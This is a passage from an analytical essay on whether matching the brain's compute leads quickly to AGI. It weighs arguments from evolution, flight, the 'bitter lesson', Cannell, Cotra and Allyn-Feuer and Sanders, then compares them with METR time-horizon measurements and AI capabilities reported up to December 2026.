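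A much larger effect would require algorithmic progress to speed up further progress. Better algorithms would let a company run more or smarter AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the algorithms further. Economists describe this with a number r, defined so that doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each round of improvement produces a bigger one and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips, whereas progress slows if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

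Epoch AI points out two flaws in these estimates. Most assume that algorithms improve only threefold a year, and a faster rate would raise r. They also credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for this would lower r. If the big savings appear only at scale, a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run short of improvements they could use. Ho leans towards thinking this bottleneck is strong, and puts the chance of a gain of five orders of magnitude in one year at about 15 percent. Data may be less of an obstacle. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Patel and Han, noted that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in training text by trying different collections and measuring the results.

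Sarma and colleagues consider AI speeding up AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in ability. This speed-up also changes what step (c) has to show, because a developer who passes a threshold without knowing how to build AGI may still have enough compute to run systems that help find out. Useful AI researchers could need much less compute than AGI, and a brain-based estimate doesn't indicate how much they need.

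## Step three: the case that enough compute is nearly enough, and the case against

Step (c) of Garfinkel's argument is that developers with the threshold amount of compute would need little else to train broadly capable systems quickly. A defender has to show that few ideas are missing and that researchers would find them quickly.

### What evolution managed without a designer

The oldest argument starts from the fact that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything about it. Moravec made this argument in 1976, comparing AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had all achieved before people did. Shulman and Bostrom set out a version in steps:

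1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, producing it was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will probably build human-level AI before long.

In another version of the argument, engineers rerun evolution on computers, but no foreseeable computer could do that without enormous reductions in the computation required. The version above avoids this problem by assuming that engineers search better than evolution does. That assumption needs independent support, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

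The second premise is less safe than it looks because of the selection effect mentioned earlier. Even if intelligence arises on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet will find that evolution produced it there.

How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and you are one of them. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist, so you still think heads and tails are equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour hypotheses on which more people like you exist, so you think tails is 100 times more likely than heads.

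The self-indication assumption fully supports the second premise, since easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many observers like us. Someone who accepts the assumption would still believe that intelligence evolves easily even if the biological evidence favored the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation. An even stranger consequence of the assumption is that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many people like us must become certain that we live in one.

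Under self-sampling, our existence isn't evidence either way, so we have to rely on the biological record. Abilities that evolved outside our line of descent are especially informative, because we could exist without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

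But nervous systems evolved only once, so they may have been very hard to produce, and no other living species has reached human level. An online commenter also pointed to old fossil data, which suggest that relative brain size stagnated throughout the age of the dinosaurs and rose only after the mass extinction that ended it. If so, crows and elephants may owe their intelligence to the same lucky event as we do.

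The timing of human evolution limits how much luck could have been involved. Suppose that our ancestors had to pass n "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the period in which Earth can support life. On the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, the chance that they are complete by a fraction f of that period is about f^n. Humans appeared after 4.5 billion years with about 1.1 billion left, so f is 0.8. With seven hard steps, only about 21 percent of successful planets would have finished this early, and with twenty steps about 1 percent. This practically rules out hundreds of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

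They conclude that the selection-effect objection can be "wholly or moderately defused", depending on which assumption is right. That is a fair conclusion about the second premise, but it doesn't establish step (c). A step counts as hard in this model only if evolution would typically need billions of years for it. An innovation that took 50 million years therefore counts as easy, but engineers might need five years or a hundred to match it. The forecast in the fourth premise depends entirely on the phrase "before long", and the evolutionary evidence doesn't support any particular length of time.

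### Birds, planes and engine power

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that evolution produces complex, efficient and mysterious designs even where a simple one would do, so the brain's complexity is hardly any evidence that AGI is difficult. He also argues that larger networks and longer training make the design problem easier, so developers need fewer insights. A character called Shorty concludes from this that once developers can train a network as big as a brain for as long as a human lifetime, the remaining details should take only a few years.

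Shorty makes the same kind of forecast about flight from the viewpoint of the late 1800s. Birds show that winged machines are possible, and the key variable is an engine's power-to-weight ratio, so flying machines should appear soon after engines match bird muscle. Longs, a sceptic, replies that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them.

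Before he had any data, Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable for flight, then hired an assistant to collect figures for historical engines. Engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle at about the time the Wright brothers flew in 1903. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but that progress in engines determined the decade in which it was invented.

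His first premise is persuasive. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth much harder, and a longer childhood would leave children exposed to predators for longer. These disadvantages created strong selection pressure to keep the brain small by using instincts and specialised parts. Some of those instincts may exist to make people reproduce rather than to make them clever. The brain would therefore look just as intricate even if a simple network ten times its size could do the same work. A sceptic who names a feature of the brain that AI lacks must also show that AGI needs it, and that researchers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough compute.

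Still, refuting a bad argument for long delays does not by itself make short delays likely. Kokotajlo calls flight "weak evidence" and would like someone to study other attempts to build something that nature had already produced.

Flight was an unusually favourable case because inventors could see whether a machine stayed in the air, calculate how much lift it needed, and test ideas quickly. The Wrights compared wing shapes in a wind tunnel and used gliders to work out how to steer, so they had much of the missing knowledge before they had an engine. AI researchers have no agreed measure of general intelligence, and a test at full scale can take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The analogy is better for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer in seconds, than for running a company.

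Insights are easy to miss, even with hindsight. To show how powerful engines simplify design, Kokotajlo sketched a craft with rotors above a low centre of gravity, an arrangement that was supposed to keep it stable but wouldn't have. He later wrote that the embarrassment made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

Engineers seem to have had much more trouble with walking than with flight. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, note that an ant has only 250,000 neurons but walks over rough ground almost as soon as it becomes an adult. Carlsmith's central estimate implies 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s for an ant, which home computers reached in the early 2000s. Yet when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, the most agile robots relied on hand-designed control algorithms, and one that DeepMind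 had trained with a neural network still tripped regularly on flat surfaces.

So the delay after matching an ant's computing rate was about twenty years. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because robots had worse bodies than ants, and ants inherit their skill instead of learning it. But human newborns inherit a good deal too, so the point about inheritance would also apply to a lifetime estimate.

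### General methods and cheaper experiments

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described what he called the "bitter lesson" of seventy years of AI research. General methods that could use more computation repeatedly overtook programs with human knowledge built into them. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs modelled on how masters think. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

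A defender of step (c) can turn this history into an argument. General methods improve with compute, developers already have such methods, and they will have far more compute, so they should reach human-level ability without many new insights. The weak premise is the second, because it assumes that current methods are general enough. Sutton's history includes cases where that assumption would have been true and cases where it might have been false. In chess, it would have been true decades before a machine beat the world champion in 1997. Researchers had understood the basic idea of searching through moves since the 1950s, and mostly had to wait for better hardware and improve the details. In Go, the techniques of 2006 might not have reached professional level with any affordable amount of compute.

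Compute also helps researchers find ideas. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, compares deep-learning research to writing software in a world where compiling a large program takes months. He thinks researchers have plenty of ideas but too little hardware to test them. Kokotajlo mentions that developers can also use compute to search for new designs automatically.

A company that can barely pay for one run at the threshold learns little if it fails. If its compute then grows 5.2-fold a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures for spending and prices, it will be able to afford a hundred such runs in roughly three years. If its budget stops growing at the threshold and its compute grows only because chip prices fall, getting there will take roughly eleven years or more. How long (c) takes therefore depends partly on what happens to (b) after the threshold.

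This makes a short delay more plausible but doesn't establish how long the delay would be. Nobody knows whether the missing idea would turn up after a hundred attempts or a hundred thousand, or whether researchers would think to try it. The general methods in Sutton's examples are the ones that eventually won, so they are weak evidence of how long finding the next one will take.

### One scale for brains and machines

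In 2022, Cannell made the most direct case that enough compute is nearly sufficient for AGI. He proposed that the capability of a successful brain or neural network rises with the total compute that goes into its learning. For a brain, that total is roughly the number of operations it performs before maturity.

He added that the human brain has no special ingredient, since it looks like an enlarged primate brain and our ancestors had too little time after splitting from other apes to evolve a major new part. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^25 operations by the age of 30. Since the largest training runs were about to reach that level, he gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2032. He did not expect scaling alone to be enough, but thought researchers would find the necessary algorithms once they had enough compute to test them.

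From least compute to most, Cannell's six whole brains belong to a roundworm, a honeybee, a lizard, a cat, a raven and a human, which is roughly how most people would rank their intelligence. But in his figures the animals fall in the same order by number of synapses alone, and by time to maturity alone, so the six cases can't show that total compute is the right measure.

The long-finned pilot whale is a harder case. According to Cannell, it may have about twice as many neurons as a human in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, but it matures about 50 percent faster. Its total compute should then be roughly equal to a human's or somewhat higher. Cannell explains the whale's lesser achievements partly by the open ocean, which offers less to learn from and few chances to use tools. This is reasonable, but it relies on the quality of experience, which his formula leaves out.

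The comparison between brains and machines is much looser. The next table uses Cannell's compute figures and his rough judgements about which systems are similar.

| Brain or brain region | Operations | Comparable AI system | Operations | Machine's total relative to the brain's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10^17 | DQN, which plays Atari games | 4 × 10^15 | 1/25 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 | 25 times |
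| Human language areas | 10^24 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | About 1/3 |

If the formula worked equally well for brains and machines, the last column would stay roughly constant, but it varies by a factor of more than 600. Cannell also allows that the Atari program might be closer to a lizard, which would make the range 100 times wider. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because nobody has a good way to compare a cat with a program that plays Minecraft. But a forecaster needs this ratio to estimate how much compute an AI would need to match a person.

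The brains' total compute is uncertain too. Cannell assumes that each synapse performs 100 operations a second, although he puts the average firing rate at about once a second. Using the average would lower every brain's total a hundredfold without changing their ranking, and GPT-3 would then already have used more compute than a human brain.

Cannell says he picked his examples semi-randomly, according to their importance, before doing any calculations, and that adding hundreds more would give much the same result. But he picked only successful systems, so his list can show that success requires a lot of compute, though it can't show how often systems with a lot of compute succeed. For contrast, he includes the computers that secured the Ethereum cryptocurrency network until 2022, which learned nothing despite performing the equivalent of about 5 × 10^28 operations, 5,000 times his figure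 for a human. He accepts that compute only limits capability, so the pattern is good evidence that compute is necessary. He expects researchers to find the right algorithm soon because of the cost of experiments, which is the argument from the previous section.

### Whether Cotra's estimate is an upper bound

Cotra's estimate can support a different sort of argument, because it describes a method that people already know how to carry out. Karnofsky defended it as a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

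- A very large neural network, trained with methods not too far from those of 2020, would become transformative if developers gave it enough compute and suitable tasks.
- Developers will be able to afford this by some year Y.
- If a cheaper method appears earlier, somebody will use it.
- So transformative AI will probably arrive by year Y.

The argument doesn't require AGI's developers to use deep learning, though Yudkowsky wrote as if it did. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he predicts that if AGI arrives in 2040, its makers will have taken a route that Cotra didn't know how to take. Karnofsky can accept that, since a better route would only make AGI arrive sooner. He also doubted that a new approach would take over so soon, because neural networks had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He thought the frequent changes of approach before 2012 probably reflected a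 lack of progress.

Yudkowsky's stronger reply, described earlier, is that Cotra's design might not work at any size. He called the first premise "not only tentative but probably false", while Karnofsky considered a slightly modified version "tentative and probably true".

Their disagreement is therefore largely about how likely the method is to work. If it has a 60 percent chance of working, and developers have a 50 percent chance of being able to afford it by year Y, the argument gives at least a 30 percent chance of transformative AI by then. If the method has only a 20 percent chance of working, that minimum falls to 10 percent. Other methods could raise the chance above either minimum, but the argument doesn't include an estimate of how much.

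Cotra knew that being able to afford a training run wasn't the same as having transformative AI. She expected her model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI by very early dates such as 2025, when developers might still lack data, testing or regulatory approval. She expected it to underestimate the probability by distant dates such as 2075, because researchers would probably have found another route. But she thought these errors roughly balanced, and recommended reading her results as a central estimate of when transformative AI would arrive.

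*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with foreseeing the importance of scale, but considers its date in the 2050s no longer plausible. If AGI arrives earlier, the date was wrong as a central estimate but still holds as an upper bound. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, objects that estimating the compute required for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That verdict seems premature, since nobody has yet measured how much AGI requires. But a bound that may be decades too late is of little use to someone who wants to know how soon AGI will follow a given amount of compute.

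The bound also applies to a much higher threshold than the one used in most versions of step (c). Even with short training examples, Cotra's median for a brain-sized network is 10^31 FLOP, ten million times her unadjusted lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP. Someone could think she was right about the method and still doubt that anything known today would work at the lower figure.

### Ten conditions in a row

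Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat compute as one requirement among many. They wrote for a 2023 Open Philanthropy essay contest about AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour and estimated the chance that each necessary condition would be met by 2043, assuming the earlier ones were.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
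| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
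| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

This is a useful correction to an argument that stops at compute, because treating compute as the only condition means giving every other condition a probability of 100 percent. The two conditions closest to step (c), the algorithms and fast learning, have a combined probability of 24 percent, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that researchers would find the missing ideas within twenty years.

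The overall figure is less convincing. They estimate that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, although they allow for an error of several orders of magnitude. The chips that trained GPT-6 Astra averaged about 10^15 FLOP/s each at around $3 an hour. A system as efficient as a brain would therefore cost about $3 an hour on Carlsmith's estimate, but $300,000 an hour on their lower one. Someone who trusts Carlsmith's estimate might raise the third condition to 95 percent. The fifth should then rise too, since smaller systems need fewer chips. If it also goes to 95 percent, the total becomes 4.9 percent. AGI as defined here covers cognitive work, so it doesn't require robots, and dropping that condition raises the total to 8.2 percent.

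Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that all the earlier conditions have come true. It's easy to estimate each condition on its own instead, which can make the result far too low. Suppose ten conditions each have a 70 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten come true is 0.7^10, or 2.8 percent. But suppose they all depend on whether AI turns out to be good at research, which has a 50 percent chance. Each condition has a 95 percent chance if it does and a 45 percent chance if it doesn't. Every condition still has a 70 percent chance overall, but all ten now come true about 30 percent of the time. Once nine of them have happened, AI is almost certainly good at research, so the tenth has about a 95 percent chance.

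Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this danger and say they avoided it. They raised some probabilities because a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants unusually fast, and lowered others because they expected AGI to make wars and strict regulation more likely. But the order of the conditions in their table causes another problem. If chip production has already grown massively by 2043, a war over Taiwan can't have stopped it, so deducting the full 30 percent for war probably counts some of the same risk twice. In a footnote, they allow for a different order, which would avoid the double counting if the chip estimate assumed that no war had intervened.

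Some of their evidence is also out of date. To warn that early progress doesn't guarantee a reliable product, they list 31 forecasts about self-driving cars, 27 of which had already proved too optimistic. Waymo, the market leader in their account, now sells driverless rides in several American cities. The warning still makes sense because the delay was long, but the problem turned out to be solvable.

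### A delay, a probability and a source of ideas

A defender of (c) needs to specify a delay and a probability to make it testable, and also needs a reason to expect that researchers would find the missing ideas soon enough. The number of missing ideas matters a great deal here, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose major ideas arrive at random but at a steady average pace. Two of the biggest advances since AlexNet in 2012 were the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, which works out to one every six years. The table shows the chance of finding all the missing ideas within five years of the threshold at this pace, and at three times this pace in case AI systems greatly speed up research.

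| Missing ideas | One idea every six years | One idea every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 92% |
| 2 | 20% | 71% |
| 3 | 5% | 46% |

The pace is only a guess, since someone else might count more or fewer breakthroughs, and ideas can arrive before the threshold. But the table shows that a defender who gives step (c) a 70 percent chance within five years must believe either that hardly anything is missing or that research will speed up greatly. Few of the arguments above help us choose a row. Evolutionary timing suggests that few extremely improbable steps separated humans from other apes, but an idea that is easy for evolution can still take researchers decades.

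After researchers find an idea, they still have to make it work at scale, which adds to the delay. In an online discussion of brain-like algorithms, one participant noted that deep learning took about seven years to go from AlexNet to routine industrial use, and guessed that a new family of algorithms would take less. The field would have better tools and many more trained researchers by then. Even so, a delay of a few years would take up most of a five-year forecast.

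A defender who thinks that nothing important is missing can avoid these problems. But then AI systems trained with more than the threshold compute should already be able to do much of what people can do.

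## What AI systems could do after passing the thresholds

Supercomputers matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 10^13 operations per second, long before any training run passed a lifetime estimate. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* puts this match in 2008, but it happened at least six years earlier, according to the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers. Japan's Earth Simulator took first place in June 2002 with a measured 3.6 × 10^13 operations per second (TOP500, *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*). Its predecessor, ASCI White, had a rated peak of 1.2 × 10^13 but a measured speed of only 7.2 × 10^12 (TOP500, *November 2002*, 2002). The 2008 milestone was 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, which IBM's Roadrunner was the first to reach (TOP500, *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*).

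### What became of Moravec's forecast

Readers of Moravec's 1988 book disagree about whether he expected AGI by 2010. He wrote that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030, but in a section on human equivalence he looked forty years ahead, to 2028. The book's hardware forecast was cautious. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) mentions that Virginia Tech had just linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second.

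By then Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, and got 10^14. Three supercomputers in TOP500's *June 2007* list were above that level. But in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines of this speed to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, so he no longer thought AGI would come soon after the first fast enough computer.

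The claim that AGI would follow soon after a computer somewhere matched the brain's speed is off by more than two decades. The claim that developers could build AGI if they had such a computer has hardly been tested, because the Earth Simulator ran climate models and, as Moravec noted, the supercomputers of the time were not available for robotics. A system that learns the way a child does would also have needed the whole machine for 15 years to get through a childhood at Moravec's rate.

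His adviser, John McCarthy, had taken the opposite view in the 1970s. McCarthy thought the computers of the day, which did about a million operations per second, were already fast enough. He thought AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character named Humbali defends Moravec's figure as a rough guide. Humbali thinks AGI is unlikely while the best supercomputers do 10^7 operations per second, and likely to have arrived once they do 10^19. The chips that trained GPT-6 Astra together averaged about 10^20, so even a range that ends at a million times Moravec's estimate was too narrow.

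### Two ways to measure ability

To compare systems from different years, researchers need a scale that suits both weak and strong ones. The best known is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays experienced programmers, machine-learning specialists and security specialists to do more than a hundred computer tasks. For most tasks, the average time of the people who succeed becomes the task's length. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

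chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

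Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. Those figures imply that b is about 0.6, and extending the curve to 99 percent success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, so the seven-second figure is only a rough indication of how unreliable the model was.

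The tasks are also tidier than most work. A computer scores them, and METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire with no background on the project could do in two hours. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that none of the tasks involves other agents, that mistakes have consequences in few of them, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons not to read a horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. They matter less for comparing one year's models with another's on the same tasks.

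The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to paid work. It gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation, and measures how often reviewers judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The index is too new to cover the earlier thresholds.

### After each lifetime threshold

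The table gives the approximate horizon of the best measured model when training runs passed each lifetime estimate, and one, three and five years later.

| Threshold (FLOP) | First known run past it | At the time | One year later | Three years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10^22 | 2017 | Not measured | Not measured | A few seconds | 30 seconds |
| 5.7 × 10^23 | October 2021 | Under 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 40 minutes | A working week |
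| 9 × 10^24 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Little change | 12 hours | – |
| 5.7 × 10^26 | July 2025, if Grok 4 counts | 2 to 3 hours | 16 hours or more | – | – |

The first program trained with a childhood's compute at Moravec's rate could only play Go. Its successor a year later also played chess and shogi. By 2020 the leading system was GPT-3, which wrote fluent text but could finish only the shortest of METR's tasks. ChatGPT came out five years after the threshold was crossed, and Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) estimates that the model behind it could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. Anyone who had expected AGI within those five years was wrong.

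The first year after the second crossing, at Carlsmith's central rate, looked much the same. Three years after the crossing, OpenAI was about to release o1, its first reasoning model, which had a horizon of 40 minutes. Within five years, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The horizon grew from 30 seconds to 40 hours in under four years, doubling about every 3.8 months.

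GPT-4 crossed the third threshold in 2023 with a time horizon of 4 minutes, and progress then seemed to stall. Nearly three years later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, although METR's error range was 5 to 66 hours because its test suite had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in spring 2026, and METR considered its measurements unreliable beyond that length.

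### What they could do by December 2026

AI systems were solving mathematics problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, Live Science reported. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central question in the study of shapes. Computers checked the main proofs in both cases.

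AI systems improved at freelance work almost as abruptly. The best agent scored 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The same systems did badly at work that depends on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

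AI agents also had trouble with ordinary errands. ShellBench, a test built from real requests to AI agents, includes emails, calendars, receipts and some phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that when agents were given each task three times, even the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded every time on fewer than half of them. In 79.5 percent of cases, agents overlooked that a child had to be picked up from school.

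AI companies' own records show much shorter horizons than METR's tests do. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours. That is double the share in March 2026, but a working week is at least ten times as long as these assignments. The agents completed 79 percent of assignments when monitoring training runs and 25 percent when writing the software that serves models to customers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents could do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80 percent success, and that benchmark trends imply figures 33 to 41 times longer. Some of the gap arises because METR's human testers start without background knowledge, while an employee who knows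 the project might need a tenth of the time.

AI systems had not reached AGI by the definition used here, which requires doing most cognitive work at human level or better. The best agent still fell short on nearly three fifths of freelance projects. But AI systems seem to meet Garfinkel's wording in step (c), "a large portion of the things humans can do", since they prove famous conjectures, do week-long programming tasks about half the time and match a professional on two freelance projects in five.

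### Too many things grew at once

The later systems in the table were trained with more compute than the threshold, so we can't infer from their abilities what the threshold amount alone would achieve. GPT-6 Astra used about 1,750 times the compute a brain uses during childhood at Carlsmith's rate. It also had better algorithms and data than the models of 2021, far more reinforcement learning, and time to reason before answering.

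Training compute alone explains the gains poorly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about five times as much compute as GPT-4, but its horizon was more than 30 times longer. Astra used about ten times as much as GPT-5, and its horizon was about 17 times longer.

Much of the jump seems to come from reinforcement learning. The forecast *METR Time Horizons* describes something like stagnation in the record at 80 percent success after GPT-4, then rapid improvement when companies scaled up this training. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which fits the pattern of strong mathematics and weak judgement. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, credits much of recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and programs that verify a model's work. ShellBench offers some support for this, since Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 percent in one software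 environment and 38.1 percent in another with the same training.

Training totals also exclude the compute that a model uses while working. OpenAI ran ten thousand agents for 88 hours on one problem, which adds up to about a hundred years of running time.

AI systems have also begun to speed up AI research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI. That share is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who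 think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

### The same compute, three years later

A sharper test compares models trained with about the same compute but with older and newer methods. For example, one could compare the first leading model to use about 10^24 FLOP with a later, smaller model that used the same amount. Developers often publish the parameter and token counts needed to estimate a language model's training compute, which is about 6 × parameters × tokens.

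Google's PaLM, from April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and learned from 780 billion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, has 8.2 billion parameters and learned from 36 trillion tokens, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The scores below come from the developers' own reports, and each row includes a model trained with much more compute.

| Test | PaLM (2022) | Qwen3-8B (2025) | Larger model |
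|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | 69% | 77% | GPT-4: 86% |
| Schoolchildren's word problems | 57% | 90% | GPT-4: 92% |
| American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 2024 | – | 76% | o1: 74% |

Qwen3-8B used slightly less compute than PaLM but does better on both tests they share. On the mathematics competition, it matches o1, the best reasoning model of late 2024, while GPT-4o, a non-reasoning OpenAI model from the same year, solved only about 12 percent of the problems. Three years of better methods therefore improved mathematical performance a great deal, but improved general knowledge less. Qwen3-8B remains well behind GPT-4 on general knowledge, perhaps because a network with so few parameters can't store as many facts.

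Qwen3-8B's reasoning also takes little computation. Writing 30,000 tokens of working takes roughly 10^15 FLOP, about what a brain would perform in one second at Carlsmith's central estimate. Human contestants have an average of twelve minutes per problem.

But Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, and used earlier models to write some of its training text. Training the largest of these teacher models took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that and the earlier models brings the total to somewhere near 10^25, though a teacher's training compute is shared among all the models that learn from it. A developer with only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and no access to other models could not have made the same model in 2025.

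An exam problem takes minutes, so none of these scores shows that a model of this size could carry out a week-long project. METR could test this by running its tasks on models from successive years, each trained with about 10^24 FLOP and without a larger teacher model. If their time horizons rose nearly as fast as those of the largest models, compute at Carlsmith's threshold would look close to sufficient. If their horizons stayed at minutes, the success of the largest models would depend on compute far above that threshold.

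### How the forecasts did

Garfinkel was right that compute could not keep growing at the rate on OpenAI's graph, but the slowdown in AI progress he expected has not come. METR's original paper found that time horizons doubled every seven months, according to a review at emptysqua.re, and Faisal puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026. Garfinkel's pessimistic reading assumed that the return on compute would stay as low as the graph implied, but reinforcement learning and better algorithms raised it. His doubts about the three-step argument were more accurate, because AI systems passed several thresholds without reaching AGI.

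OpenAI was right to advise preparing for systems far outside the capabilities of 2018. Brockman's suggestion that AGI might come sooner than people commonly expected is harder to judge, because he gave no date.

Yudkowsky's 2021 guess that a brain-sized GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3 covered both its loss and its behaviour. He seems to have been wrong about the loss, since *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the scaling laws have mostly held. He can point to the flat stretch after GPT-4 as evidence on behaviour, though it ended when companies added a different kind of training to the GPT design. Nobody has trained a pure text predictor as large as the one he described, so his guess about behaviour is still unresolved. But networks of this general kind had got much further by 2026 than his guess suggested. He did better on the date of AGI, which he expected sooner than Cotra's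 median of about 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because something else would replace it. Most current forecasts are also earlier than Cotra's median.

Kurzweil expected that in 2023 a $1,000 computer would match his estimate of the brain's computing speed, 2 × 10^16 operations per second. A high-end gaming card that year was about 250 times slower than that. His error made little difference, because companies bought tens of thousands of chips at a time instead of waiting for one cheap machine.

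### Five years from which threshold?

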